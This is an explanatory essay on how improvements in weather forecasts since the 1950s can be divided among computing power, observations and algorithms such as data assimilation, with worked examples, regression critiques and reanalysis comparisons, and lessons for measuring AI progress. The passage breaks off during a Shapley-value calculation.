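# How much of the improvement in weather forecasts came from computing power, observations and algorithms, and what this teaches about measuring AI progress

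## How a weather forecast is made and scored

In numerical weather prediction, a computer program takes an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere and applies the laws of physics to calculate later states. Meteorologists have issued such forecasts in real time since 1954, and they have steadily improved. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports a gain of about one day per decade for forecasts three to ten days ahead. For example, a six-day forecast in 2015 was about as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005.

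Three inputs improved over that period. Computers became ten times faster about every five years, satellites began to observe the whole globe, and scientists found better ways to represent the atmosphere and use the observations. Because all three improved at once, we cannot tell from forecast scores alone how much each contributed. Researchers who study progress in artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem, since the computing power, data and methods used to train AI models have also improved together.

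### From observations to a finished forecast

The American meteorologist Cleveland Abbe and the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed the approach at the start of the twentieth century. They treated forecasting as an initial value problem, which means calculating the atmosphere's later state from its current state and equations for how it changes. Accuracy then depends on how well one knows the starting state and how well one can solve the equations.

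A forecast begins with observations. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, count more than 10,000 surface stations, 1,000 upper-air stations (which release weather balloons), 7,000 ships, 3,000 specially equipped aircraft and about 230 satellites. Much of the evidence on forecast progress comes from one user of this network, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European states founded in 1975 to forecast the weather several days ahead. ECMWF receives 800 million observations a day, and its physics-based system uses 60 million of them, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Many of these observations are indirect. A satellite instrument typically measures radiation coming up from the atmosphere, so the forecast system has to calculate what radiation its simulated atmosphere would give off and compare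 the two.

The next step, data assimilation, combines the new observations with a short forecast that started some hours earlier. The result, called the analysis, is an estimate of wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at every point of a three-dimensional grid. Starting from the analysis, the forecast model calculates how these quantities will change at each grid point over the next few minutes, updates them, and repeats. In 2015, ECMWF's main model had about two million columns of air, spaced 16 km apart, and moved forward ten minutes at a time, so a ten-day forecast took 1,440 steps.

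Some processes, such as turbulence and individual rain clouds, are smaller than the grid spacing. Meteorologists use partly empirical formulas to estimate their average effect from the conditions in the surrounding grid cell, a technique called parameterization. Xue, Droegemeier and Weber (2008), in *Numerical Prediction of High-Impact Local Weather*, regard these formulas and the coarseness of the grid as the largest sources of error in forecast models.

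Forecasters can't tell from a single run how reliable it is, so forecasting centers also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts (50 at ECMWF in 2015) with slightly different starting conditions and model physics. Forecasters can be confident where the runs stay close together, and the centers publish probabilities, for example of rain, where they diverge. In 2015, ECMWF's computers ran the main forecast and the ensemble twice a day, each time completing about 40 billion grid-column calculations in two and a half hours.

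Errors in a forecast's starting conditions can cause errors far away and days later. Bauer and colleagues describe a six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 that went badly wrong over Europe. Researchers traced the error back along the path of an atmospheric wave to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there are few wind observations. When they reran the forecast while holding that region close to the analysis, about half of the European error disappeared. Bauer and colleagues present this as a case of poor starting conditions. But holding the region close to the analysis also removes any error the forecast model was adding there, so the experiment does not fully separate errors in the starting conditions from errors in the model.

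### Data assimilation

The principle behind data assimilation is a weighted average. Suppose an earlier six-hour forecast puts the temperature at some place at 12 °C, and a thermometer there reads 15 °C. Past comparisons show that such forecasts have an error variance (the average squared error) of 4, and such thermometers an error variance of 1. If the two errors are independent and neither source runs systematically warm or cold, the best linear combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

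analysis = (12/4 + 15/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 14.4 °C

The inverse variances add up, so the analysis has an error variance of 1 / (1/4 + 1/1) = 0.8, lower than that of either source. The same rule can take the form of a correction to the forecast:

analysis = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), where K = forecast variance / (forecast variance + observation variance)

Here K is 0.8, so the estimate moves four-fifths of the way from the forecast to the thermometer reading. If the forecast had been as accurate as the thermometer, K would have been 0.5.

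A real system does this for millions of values at once, and their errors are correlated across places and quantities. A forecast that is too warm in one spot is probably also too warm 50 km away, and its winds are probably wrong too. The system needs estimates of these correlations so that it can use one observation to correct its estimate of the surrounding air.

Four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var, accounts for when each observation was made. Satellites and aircraft report continuously, but the simple average treats all observations as simultaneous. 4D-Var takes a window of several hours (12 at ECMWF) and searches for the starting state from which the forecast model best matches all the observations at the times they were taken. The starting state must also stay reasonably near the earlier short forecast, and the weights again depend on the error variances. To find this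 state, the computer runs the model through the window, measures the misfit, adjusts the starting state and repeats. Bauer and colleagues count about 100 model iterations per window. Because the model simulates the physics of the atmosphere, a measurement late in the window can correct the estimate of the air upstream several hours earlier, including quantities that nobody measured.

The method took more than ten years to develop. ECMWF put it into daily use in 1997, Météo-France in 2000, Britain's Met Office in 2004, the Japanese and Canadian services in 2005 and the US Naval Research Laboratory in 2009.

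### How meteorologists score forecasts

The standard measure for testing large-scale forecasts is the 500 hPa height, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its sea-level value. This is about 5.5 kilometers up. A map of this height shows the troughs and ridges that steer storms.

One common score is the root-mean-square error. It is calculated by squaring the difference between the forecast height and the height in the analysis for the same time at each point on the map, averaging the squares over the region, and taking the square root. The result is in meters, and large misses count heavily. The score favors cautious forecasts, since a smooth forecast that leaves out uncertain detail tends to have a lower error than a sharp one that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place.

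The other is the anomaly correlation. Heights differ between the tropics and the poles and between summer and winter, and any forecast that followed the calendar would get most of that right. The anomaly correlation removes this easy part by subtracting the seasonal average from both maps. With f for the forecast, a for the analysis and c for the seasonal average, its simplest form is

anomaly correlation = Σ(f − c)(a − c) / √[Σ(f − c)² × Σ(a − c)²]

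with the sums running over all points of the map. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast whose departures from average have nothing to do with the real ones scores about 0. Below 0.6, according to the user guide that ECMWF publishes, the positions of weather systems in the forecast are no longer of use to forecasters. Meteorologists often write these scores as percentages, and treat 80% as a mark of high accuracy.

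Both numbers are hard for outsiders to interpret, so meteorologists usually convert them into days. They choose a threshold and find the lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made) at which the average score falls below it. If the score fell below 60% after seven days in one decade and after eight days in the next, the gain is one day. ECMWF's main published score for its single forecast is the lead time at which the anomaly correlation drops below 80%. The US weather service keeps a similar chart, with values from 1989 to 2025, which NOAA's *Global Model Verification (Medium-Range Weather)* lists as "useful forecast day".

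Some weather patterns are easier to predict than others, so a run of difficult seasons can hide an improvement in the forecasts. ECMWF considered this possibility when it examined an apparent pause in its scores in 2013. The centre now also scores forecasts from ERA5, a reanalysis (a rerun of past observations through one fixed forecast system). Because the ERA5 system does not change, changes in its scores mostly reflect the weather, and the difference between the two sets of scores is a better guide to real improvement.

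The other complication is that a forecast center usually scores its forecasts against its own analysis, which also changes. In June 2020, ECMWF introduced an upgrade that drew more information from the observations. Forecasts for the upper air in the tropics then appeared to get 1 to 3% worse when scored against the analysis, but there was little overall change when they were scored against the observations themselves. The forecasts were about as good as before, and the apparent decline came from the change in the analysis.

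### The record since the 1950s

A group in Princeton made the first computer forecasts in 1950, for days that had already passed, and a group in Stockholm made the first real-time ones in 1954. For years, forecasts were useful only about a day ahead. *Maturity of Operational Numerical Weather Prediction* (Kalnay, Lord and McPherson, 1998) calls the accuracy of even two-day forecasts in the 1960s "rather poor", and *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (ThatsMaths, 2020) describes forecasts beyond one day as doubtful around 1970. Between 1980 and 2020, forecasts gained about one day of range per decade, so a one-week forecast in 2020 was about as good as a three-day forecast in 1980.

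Simmons and Hollingsworth (2001), in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, found that forecasts for the northern hemisphere had gained about one day over the preceding decade. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which has far fewer land stations and balloons, had gained about as much in only three years. Skill is now almost equal in the two hemispheres.

Current figures for how far ahead forecasts are useful depend on the choice of score. The user guide for the system that ECMWF introduced in May 2026 uses the 0.6 threshold and gives a range of about eight or nine days for a single forecast of good quality, and about ten days for the average of the ensemble. *Weather and Climate Forecasting*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), describes ten-day skill as "little more than a dream" in 1976 and a reality in February 2010. Such an exact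 date suggests a monthly score, and winter months are often easier to predict than the yearly average. In 2024, after ECMWF had refined the grid of its ensemble from 18 to 9 km, the yearly average range of its temperature forecasts over Europe passed ten days for the first time. That range was measured with a score for probability forecasts, which has its own threshold. All these ranges are shorter than the roughly two weeks that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated as the limit of predictability.

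Even over a single year, the measured improvement can depend on the score used. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, report that the root-mean-square error of the six-day forecast was the lowest yet in both hemispheres in the 12 months to July 2025. The 80% lead time for the same forecasts showed no clear gain, partly because variations in the weather masked it. Measured against ERA5, though, the improvement was the largest in over a decade, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. The machine-learned models that ECMWF now runs beside its physics-based model were ahead of it by about another third of a day.

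### Why the inputs overlap

Bauer and colleagues doubt that anyone can neatly divide the credit for this record among computing power, observations and methods. A more accurate forecast model produces short forecasts that agree better with the observations. This improves data assimilation, so the system can take in more observations, which improves the forecasts again.

The extra computation needed for a finer grid is hard to estimate. Halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells, and Thompson and colleagues assume that computation also rises eightfold. Their estimate leaves out the time step. The calculation becomes unstable if air crosses too much of a cell in one step, so smaller cells normally require shorter steps. Xue and colleagues include this and get 2⁴ = 16 times the processing and 8 times the memory. They explain that in practice the vertical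 layers are already thin and need less refinement, and the time step does not always have to halve, but the parameterizations tend to become more elaborate. They settle on a factor of eight for each doubling of horizontal resolution alone.

ECMWF reduced its grid spacing from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. Wedi (2014), in *Increasing horizontal resolution in numerical weather prediction and climate simulations*, says resolution doubled about every eight years. By the factor-of-eight rule, this refinement multiplied the computation needed for a forecast by roughly 12,700. Computers that became ten times faster every five years would have gained a factor of about 25 million over the same 37 years. This rough calculation leaves a factor of about 2,000 for everything else that uses compute, including ensembles, 4D-Var, extra vertical layers and more detailed physics.

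A finer grid can require new methods as well as more computing power. Standard parameterizations of rain clouds assume that the clouds are much smaller than a grid cell. At a spacing of a few kilometers, the model begins to produce the larger clouds itself, and that assumption fails. The equations may also need to change. Most global models have neglected the vertical acceleration of air, which is reasonable for large weather systems but poor for thunderstorms. ECMWF's *The current forecasting equations are still valid near km-scale resolution* reports that this simplification still works in the lower atmosphere at 2.8 km, while the center develops different numerical methods in case finer grids need them. Better methods can also save compute. ECMWF's *Global non-hydrostatic convection-permitting medium-range forecasts* reports that a faster algorithm for the spectral transforms, one part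 of the calculation, more than halved the computation needed for that part in tests at a resolution far finer than that of daily forecasts.

Data assimilation is harder still to classify, because it is an algorithm, uses a good share of the compute, and determines how much the observations help. The thermometer from the earlier example cut the error variance from 4 to 0.8. Suppose the assimilation system wrongly took the thermometer's error variance to be 16 instead of 1. K would fall to 0.2, and the error variance of the analysis would be 0.8² × 4 + 0.2² × 1 = 2.6, so the same reading would deliver less than half of the improvement.

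Satellites had supplied large amounts of data since the 1980s, but forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere caught up with those for the Northern Hemisphere only after 1999, when variational assimilation made it possible to use the satellite measurements well. The satellites, the assimilation algorithm and the computers could equally be credited with this improvement. Without the satellites, there would have been little data to assimilate over the southern oceans, and the algorithm needed computers that could run a forecast model a hundred times before the forecast itself began.

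Researchers have classified the sources of improvement differently. Kalnay and colleagues name better models, observations and assimilation as the three requirements for progress, and treat computers as what makes those improvements usable. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, also use three categories, and count finer resolution as an improvement of the forecast model. Thompson and colleagues compare forecast error with computing power and credit most of the gain to computing, but add "and in the algorithms needed to harness it". Two entries in the table, from ECMWF's list for June 2020, show that even the parts of one upgrade can be hard to classify.

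| Improvement | Label in the literature | What else it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Finer grid | Källén and Magnusson: forecast model. Thompson and colleagues: computing power | New numerical methods and physics |
| Better formulas for clouds and radiation | Källén and Magnusson: forecast model | More calculation per grid cell |
| 4D-Var | Bauer and colleagues: model initialization | About 100 model iterations per window |
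| Time step in the last stage of 4D-Var cut from 900 to 450 seconds | ECMWF: data assimilation | Twice as many steps in that stage |
| Filter for dusty air that rejects fewer infrared measurements | ECMWF: use of observations | A new rule, with no new instrument |
| More observations available | Källén and Magnusson: observations | Assimilation methods that can use them |
| Ensembles | Bauer and colleagues: a heading of their own | Dozens of extra model runs |

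A study that reports a large share for "the model" may therefore be measuring, in part, what another study calls computing power.

Even with agreed labels, the shares may not add up to the whole. Suppose a center installs the thermometer from the earlier example and also improves its forecast model, lowering the variance of the short forecast from 4 to 1. Together the two changes reduce the error variance of the analysis from 4 to 0.5, a gain of 3.5. Removing the thermometer would raise it by only 0.5 and going back to the old model by only 0.3, a total of 0.8, because each change makes up for most of the loss of the other. The shares can also add up to more than the whole. With the badly weighted thermometer, installing the instrument and correcting its weight together gain 3.2, but removing the instrument would lose all 3.2 and restoring the wrong weight would lose 1.8, a total of 5.0.

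For this reason, there is no single answer to what percentage of the improvement came from each input. The studies that try to separate the inputs do better with a narrower question, estimating how much skill would be lost if one input had stayed at its old level. They differ in the inputs, periods and forecast systems they cover.

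## Forecast error set against computing power over time

To estimate how much computers contributed, Thompson and colleagues compared several decades of errors in US temperature forecasts with the computing power available at the time. They made similar comparisons for chess, Go, protein folding and oil exploration. They report that computing power explains 73 to 94% of the variation in forecast error, and conclude that it accounts for half or more of all improvement across the five fields. The correlation is strong, but observations and methods improved over the same years, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from computing power.

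### The regression

The errors come from the *Annual Mean Absolute Error Charts* of the Weather Prediction Center, the part of the US weather agency NOAA that forecasts daily high and low temperatures across the country up to seven days ahead. The charts show each year's mean absolute error, the average difference between forecast and actual temperatures, regardless of direction. For forecasts three days ahead, this error fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Thompson and colleagues measured computing power as the total capacity of NOAA's weather computers, which grew by 48.2% a year.

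They fitted a straight line to the errors against the logarithm of capacity, so that each tenfold increase counts as one equal step. For three-day forecasts the line is

error (°F) = 5.00 − 0.33 × log₁₀(capacity in gigaflops)

where one gigaflop is a billion calculations per second. The expected error is 5.0 °F with a one-gigaflop computer and a third of a degree lower with ten gigaflops. The line also works for much older machines. Yang (2025), in *The First Compute Arms Race*, a history of early weather computing, lists a US computer from 1968, the CDC 6600, with 0.003 gigaflops and no successor until 1973. For that machine the equation gives an error of 5.8 °F, which matches the actual figure for 1972.

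The slopes at the other lead times are similar. The last two columns of the table show a stricter test, which compares changes in error with changes in computing power from one observation to the next.

| Lead time | Observations | °F per tenfold increase | R² | °F per tenfold increase, changes only | R², changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 22 | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.21 | 0.37 |
| 4 days | 22 | −0.35 | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
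| 5 days | 22 | −0.33 | 0.92 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| 6 days | 18 | −0.36 | 0.76 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 7 days | 18 | −0.30 | 0.73 | −0.17 | 0.03 |

Computing power grew 48.2% a year, which is 0.171 factors of ten a year, or 7.7 over the 45 years from 1972 to 2017. At 0.33 °F per factor of ten, the line gives a fall in forecast error of 2.5 °F, about nine-tenths of the actual fall of 2.8 °F.

The paper's growth figures for NOAA's computing power do not quite agree. It describes a nearly trillion-fold increase from 1956 to 2017, which would require growth of 57% a year. But it also gives an annual rate of 48.2%, which would produce an increase of only about 26 billion-fold over those 61 years, and a separate table gives 51.3%. One possible reason is that the trillion-fold figure is based on only the first and last machines, while the annual rates are based on a line through all of them. The choice of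 rate makes little difference to the calculation above, since the three rates give a predicted fall of between 2.5 and 2.9 °F.

Thompson and colleagues also fitted a version in which each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed number of degrees. It fits almost as well, with an R² of 0.92 at three days. Each tenfold increase lowers the error by 8%, for a total of 47% over the period. The two versions diverge when extrapolated beyond the data. After another 7.7 factors of ten, the three-day error would be about 0.5 °F in the fixed-degree version and 1.6 °F in the fixed-percentage version.

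### Inputs that rise together

R² is the fraction of the variation in error that the line reproduces. A value of 0.94 means the points lie close to the line, but it doesn't show why. Computing power is the only input in the regression, so the slope also includes the effects of better satellites, data assimilation and forecast models.

Suppose a tenfold increase in computing power, with everything else unchanged, lowers the error by 0.1 °F, while better observations and methods lower it by 0.04 °F every year. At NOAA's growth rate, a tenfold increase takes 5.85 years, so the error would fall by 0.1 + 5.85 × 0.04 = 0.33 °F for each tenfold increase. A regression on computing power alone would give the same slope that Thompson and colleagues found, and just as close a fit, although computing power would have caused only 30% of the improvement.

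The year alone would probably predict forecast error about as well as computing power does. NOAA's computing capacity grew so steadily that regressing its logarithm on the year gives an R² of 0.98. If that fit also holds for the years in the error regression, regressing three-day errors on the year alone must give an R² between 0.86 and 0.99, because both the errors and the year closely track the logarithm of computing power. The effects of compute and time are also hard to separate in regressions of AI performance.

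*Pushing the complexity barrier* (2012), an earlier study of the German weather service, comes even closer to plotting accuracy against time, because it compares the service's 500 hPa scores with a general growth rate for computers, a doubling about every 1.5 years. It reports that the accuracy of one-day forecasts doubled roughly every ten years, and calls accuracy a "highly sub-linear function" of computing resources. At that growth rate, computing power increases a hundredfold in ten years. But since computing power in this comparison depends only on the date, the hundredfold figure describes how fast forecasts improved while computers grew, not how much a hundredfold larger computer would have improved them by itself.

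The variation that the line misses measures how far individual results scatter around it, not how much everything else contributed. Algorithms that improved steadily would add nothing to this scatter, however much they contributed. Thompson and colleagues confuse the two for chess, where R² is 0.88 and they assign the other 12% to factors such as better algorithms. Their own paper cites evidence that this figure is too small. A modern chess program running on a single personal computer from 1994 would have reached the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing power.

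### What else goes into the temperature forecasts

Human forecasters issue these temperature forecasts after comparing several forecast models (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014, *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*). Since 2004 they have used software to weight each model, and by 2008 they could rely on receiving ECMWF's forecasts. Their errors can therefore fall while NOAA's computing capacity stays the same, either because ECMWF bought a new computer or because the forecasters chose better weights.

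The forecasters also start from statistical corrections to the models, and some of these need almost no computing power. In the system that Novak and colleagues describe, the center keeps a running estimate of each model's typical error at each place, and subtracts it from the next forecast:

new estimate = 0.98 × old estimate + 0.02 × latest error

Before this correction, the average of ECMWF's ensemble in 2012 was less accurate than the human forecasters, but the corrected average beat them at five to seven days. A much older computer could have run the correction, though it would still have needed a good forecast to correct.

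The measure of computing power is also indirect, because it covers NOAA's whole system, including capacity not used for temperature forecasts. Thompson and colleagues reply that the time allowed for each forecast has stayed stable, so the computation used for each forecast should have risen with the system's capacity. That is plausible for NOAA's own models, but it doesn't cover the European ones.

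### The case for a causal reading

Thompson and colleagues accept that two trends normally cannot show that one causes the other, so they rely mainly on experiments by forecasters. Before buying a computer, NOAA can take a calculation that has to finish in one hour, let a more demanding version run for two, and see whether the forecast improves. If it does, NOAA has evidence for requesting a computer that can finish the larger calculation within the hour.

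Such tests are good evidence that more computing power improves forecasts, but the estimate of a third of a degree comes from the historical trend. A successful two-hour run would be equally consistent with a true effect of 0.33 °F or 0.1 °F per tenfold increase.

In the paper's work on protein folding, the two kinds of estimate are far apart. Across five historical programs, including AlphaFold 1 and 2, each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale. The group behind another program, Rosetta, kept the program the same and had it calculate more candidate structures for each protein. For the hardest proteins, which are the fairest comparison, the gain per tenfold increase was 0.3 points according to the paper's table (3% according to its text, which would still be less than half the historical figure). Generating more candidates may be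 a poor use of extra computing power, and a newer program might use it better. But the larger gain would then depend on both the program and the computer.

Thompson says much the same about weather. In *Q&A*, Zewe (2022) quotes him as saying that nobody simply puts an old program on a faster computer, and that users "must constantly redesign their algorithms" to benefit from the extra power. The paper's conclusion on weather includes the same qualification. With it, the result is easier to defend but no longer separates the contribution of computers from that of methods.

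The second argument is that agencies have spent more and more on computers even as the price of a calculation fell, which they probably would not have done if they expected no benefit. When NOAA replaced a Cray C-90 in 2000 with a machine that would be 28 times faster after an upgrade, it predicted a 10% improvement in daily forecasts of temperature, humidity and rain (NOAA, 2000). The percentage version of the regression gives a similar figure, 11%, for a 28-fold increase. But NOAA's figure was a prediction made at the machine's launch, and the machine was also going to run higher-resolution models. An agency would also buy a faster machine if a better method required it, so its willingness to pay does not show how much of the improvement came from the machine itself.

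The third argument is the test of changes in the table above. It measures whether the error fell by more than usual when computing power rose by more than usual, so a steady trend in both series no longer produces a correlation. At three days, the error did fall in this way. From four to seven days, the slopes still point toward improvement, but they are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and computing power accounts for at most 8% of the variation. Thompson and colleagues point out that the test is demanding, since it requires an immediate effect and scientists may need years to make full use of a new machine. This is a fair defense, and the weak results do not show that computing power was unimportant. However, they give little support to Thompson's remark to Zewe that performance "really jumps" when NOAA installs a bigger computer.

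Even the three-day result may depend on long gaps between data points. The center has error figures for forecasts three to five days ahead for every year since 1972 except 1996 and 1997, and it began forecasting six and seven days ahead in 1998. If Thompson and colleagues used the same dates at every lead time, the difference between 22 and 18 data points means only four predate 1998. Those four would then be several years apart, and satellites and methods also improved during those gaps.

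The published uncertainties are consistent with this explanation. In a regression with one input, the total squared variation in the input is the squared ratio of the residual error to the standard error of the slope. For the changes in computing power, this is (0.1861/0.0639)² = 8.5 at three days and (0.2588/0.2564)² = 1.0 at six, so the four extra steps account for almost nine-tenths of the variation behind the three-day result. When most of the information comes from such long steps, taking differences does little to separate the effects of inputs that rise together.

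A sudden loss of computing power would be a better test, because observations and scientific knowledge would stay the same. One occurred on 27 September 1999, when a fire destroyed the main Cray at the US forecasting center. NOAA's *Fire destroys NCEP's large CRAY* (1999) reports that the center quickly switched to backup runs at lower resolution. Comparing the errors of those runs with the errors of full-resolution runs for the same days would show how much the lost computing power had improved forecasts at that time.

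### Early national programs

Another comparison is between countries that started computer forecasting at different times. In the 1950s, meteorologists in several countries knew of the first successful computer forecasts, but their access to computers varied widely. Yang records when each of five national programs acquired its first dedicated computer and when it began issuing computer forecasts.

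| Country | First dedicated computer | Regular forecasts began |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | BESK, 1954 | 1954 |
| United States | IBM 701, 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | IBM 704, 1959 | 1959 |
| Canada | Bendix G-20, 1963 | 1963 |
| United Kingdom | Ferranti Meteor, 1959 | 1965 |

The dates match in four of the five countries, and Yang takes this as evidence that access to computers mattered. Japan is the clearest example. Researchers around Shigekata Syono at Tokyo University published papers on the new method from 1950 onward, but had to work with a slow relay computer. The national agency got a modern computer in 1959 and began forecasting with it the same year. However, some of the match is to be expected, because a service can hardly issue daily computer forecasts without reliable access to a computer.

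Sweden's experience shows how much the adoption of computer forecasting depended on institutions. The meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby first offered the method to the civilian weather institute, whose leaders thought such experimental work belonged in universities. He then persuaded the air force, which used the BESK computer to forecast the winds during a large military exercise in 1954. The civilian institute began its own computer forecasts in 1961 on the same machine, so computing power cannot explain the seven-year delay.

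In Britain, the choice of model made the shortage of computing power worse. The first US forecasts used a barotropic model, which assumes that the density of air depends only on pressure. That model works better for weather over the eastern United States than for the Atlantic weather that reaches Britain. Reginald Sutcliffe, the head of the British research program, preferred a baroclinic model, which also accounts for temperature but needs far more calculation. Britain's first dedicated machine could do only about 300 calculations per second, compared with 12,000 for Japan's.

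Regular British forecasts began in November 1965, after a new director, John Mason, gave the staff one month to prepare, although they had asked for another six to twelve. By then the office also had a new computer, which had arrived that year and was 200 times faster than its first. Mason's deadline clearly affected the timing, but in Britain too, several inputs rose together.

The US started computer forecasting early, but its first results were disappointing. Accuracy began to improve only in 1958, and the computer forecasts started to beat human ones around 1960. The US service moved to faster machines in 1958 and 1960, but it also worked on automating the handling of observations, which had been a serious bottleneck. The team that made the first computer forecasts in 1950 had estimated that better handling of the input alone could halve the time a forecast took.

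These histories are better evidence of what held each country back than of how much a given amount of computing power improves forecast accuracy. The table records starting dates, not forecast errors, and five countries are too few to separate the effects of computers, models and leadership statistically. The histories do show that the lack of a computer could be the main obstacle in one country, while another had a computer available before its weather service was interested in using it.

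### Seasonal forecasts

Seasonal forecasts predict average conditions, usually one to six months ahead, with models that simulate the ocean as well as the atmosphere. Several centers have issued them for more than 20 years. If computers became ten times faster every five years, as they did for weather forecasting generally, computing power grew about 10,000-fold in 20 years. Seasonal forecasts have improved much less uniformly than forecasts a few days ahead.

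In *Evaluating seasonal forecast improvements over the past two decades*, O'Reilly, MacLeod and colleagues (2025) first scored the northern winter forecasts that ECMWF, Météo-France and Britain's Met Office had issued in real time, and found no clear upward trend. This is weak evidence, since each year provides only one winter to score, compared with 365 cases for a daily forecast.

They therefore turned to hindcasts, forecasts of past seasons that the centers had run with each system. They compared the systems in pairs, using only years that both covered and equal numbers of ensemble members, and repeated each comparison 10,000 times with different random selections of members. Equal numbers matter because the average of a larger ensemble is usually more accurate, so some of the improvement that earlier studies reported came from running more forecasts, which is a fairly direct result of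 having more computing power.

With these controls, the newest systems were better in the tropics in both winter and summer. Outside the tropics, the only strong gains were in winter over the North Pacific and North America, where the systems had become better at simulating the influence of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Over Europe and Asia, improvements were patchy or absent. In summer, forecasts of the large-scale circulation outside the tropics did not consistently improve.

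O'Reilly and colleagues also checked whether systems with finer grids did better in winter outside the tropics. They tended to, but the correlation between differences in skill and differences in resolution was only 0.29 for the atmosphere's horizontal resolution (R² = 0.08), 0.30 for the number of vertical layers and 0.19 for ocean resolution. These correlations do not isolate the effect of computing power either, because resolution is only a rough stand-in for it, and newer systems usually had finer grids in all these respects along with better physics and starting conditions.

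The contrast with daily forecasts still limits how far the temperature regression can generalize. How much a tenfold increase in computing power improves forecasts depends on how predictable the weather is at the forecast's range and on whether the rest of the system can use the extra power. For example, the newest seasonal systems, most of which have finer ocean grids, forecast sea surface temperature less well than earlier systems over much of the North Atlantic. O'Reilly and colleagues think this is probably because the ocean's starting conditions are hard to estimate on those finer grids.

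## Old weather forecast again with a newer system

Meteorologists can separate the effect of the forecast system from that of the observations by using a newer system to forecast past weather again from the original observations. The old and new forecasts cover the same weather and start from the same observations, so a difference in accuracy comes from the system.

Such comparisons use reanalyses, in which forecasting centers process past observations with one fixed system, mainly to produce records of past weather and climate. If a center also starts forecasts from a reanalysis, their scores show how well that system would have done with each year's observations. If these scores rise over the years, that suggests the observations improved. The scores of the forecasts issued at the time reflect changes in both the observations and the system.

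Bengtsson (1999), in *From short-range barotropic modelling to extended-range global weather prediction*, compared forecasts from two early reanalyses with the operational forecasts, which the centers had issued at the time. ECMWF had reanalyzed observations from 1979 to 1993 with its 1994 system and made a ten-day forecast twice a month. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) had done much the same on a coarser grid, starting with observations from 1958.

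ECMWF's operational forecasts for the northern hemisphere gained about a day of range between 1979 and 1993, while the forecasts from its reanalysis did not improve. Throughout the period, the anomaly correlation of the reanalysis forecasts fell to 0.95 after about 2.5 days and to 0.6 after about seven. Bengtsson was surprised that the operational forecasts had improved as much at short range as at long range, since more accurate early forecasts would normally suggest better observations. But the reanalysis used the same observations and showed no trend, so the better starting conditions must have come from the system that processed the observations.

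### Dividing the gain between 1972 and 1990

Bengtsson also gives the anomaly correlation of five-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height in the northern hemisphere, for selected years.

| Forecasts | 1972 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCEP, system of that year | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| NCEP, 1995 system | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| ECMWF, system of that year | – | 0.65 | 0.80 (column headed 1995) |
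| ECMWF, 1995 system | – | 0.80 | 0.80 (column headed 1995) |

In the original, the last ECMWF column is labelled 1995 in the heading but 1990 in the caption. The caption is probably right, because the reanalysis Bengtsson describes stopped at 1993.

NCEP's operational score rose from 0.45 in 1972 to 0.80 in 1990. With the 1972 observations, the 1995 system would have scored 0.70, so the newer system accounts for 0.25 of the 0.35 gain, or 71%. With the 1990 observations, the same system scored 0.80, so the observations account for the other 0.10, or 29%. This calculation treats the 1990 and 1995 systems as equivalent, which seems acceptable because both score 0.80 in 1990.

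The system's part is more certain than the 0.10 because it comes from comparing two sets of forecasts for the same weather, while the 0.10 comes from comparing forecasts for 1972 with forecasts for 1990. If the weather in 1990 was easier to forecast, some of the 0.10 did not come from observations. The scores also appear to be rounded to the nearest 0.05. Even if the other two scores are exact, the true value of the 0.70 could be anywhere from 0.675 to 0.725, which would put the system's share between 64 and 79%.

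The split also depends on the choice of score. Let r be the anomaly correlation and V the average squared departure of the real heights from their seasonal average. If the forecast departures are as large on average as the real ones, then

mean squared error = 2V(1 − r)

Equal steps in r are therefore equal steps in mean squared error, and the split of 71 to 29 applies to both. Taking the square root changes it to 66 to 34. A third option is the logarithm of 1 − r, which treats equal percentage cuts in the remaining error as equal gains. The values of 1 − r are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.20, so

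- system: ln(0.55/0.30) = 0.61
- observations: ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41

and the split becomes about 60 to 40. The newer system removed 45% of the error, and the newer observations removed a third of what was left.

All three scales describe the same forecasts, and we can't choose between them from the data alone. A user whose losses grow with the squared error might prefer the first. Someone who thinks of progress as repeated percentage improvements, as AI researchers often do, would choose the logarithm. That choice gives observations a noticeably larger share of the improvement.

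### The missing combination

With two systems and two sets of observations, there are four possible combinations. Bengtsson's table has scores for only three of them.

| | 1972 observations | 1990 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 system | 0.45 | missing |
| 1995 system | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The split of 0.25 and 0.10 comes from changing the system first and the observations second. To change the observations first, we would need to know the score, x, that the 1972 system would have achieved with the observations of 1990. The observations would then account for x − 0.45 of the improvement and the system for 0.80 − x.

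One way to settle the matter is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. It averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could have arrived. With two inputs there are two orders, so

observations = ½ × [(x − 0.45) + (0.80 − 0.70)]

system = ½ × [(0.80 − x) + (0.70 − 0.45)]

These always add up to 0.35. The table shows the result for three assumed values of x.

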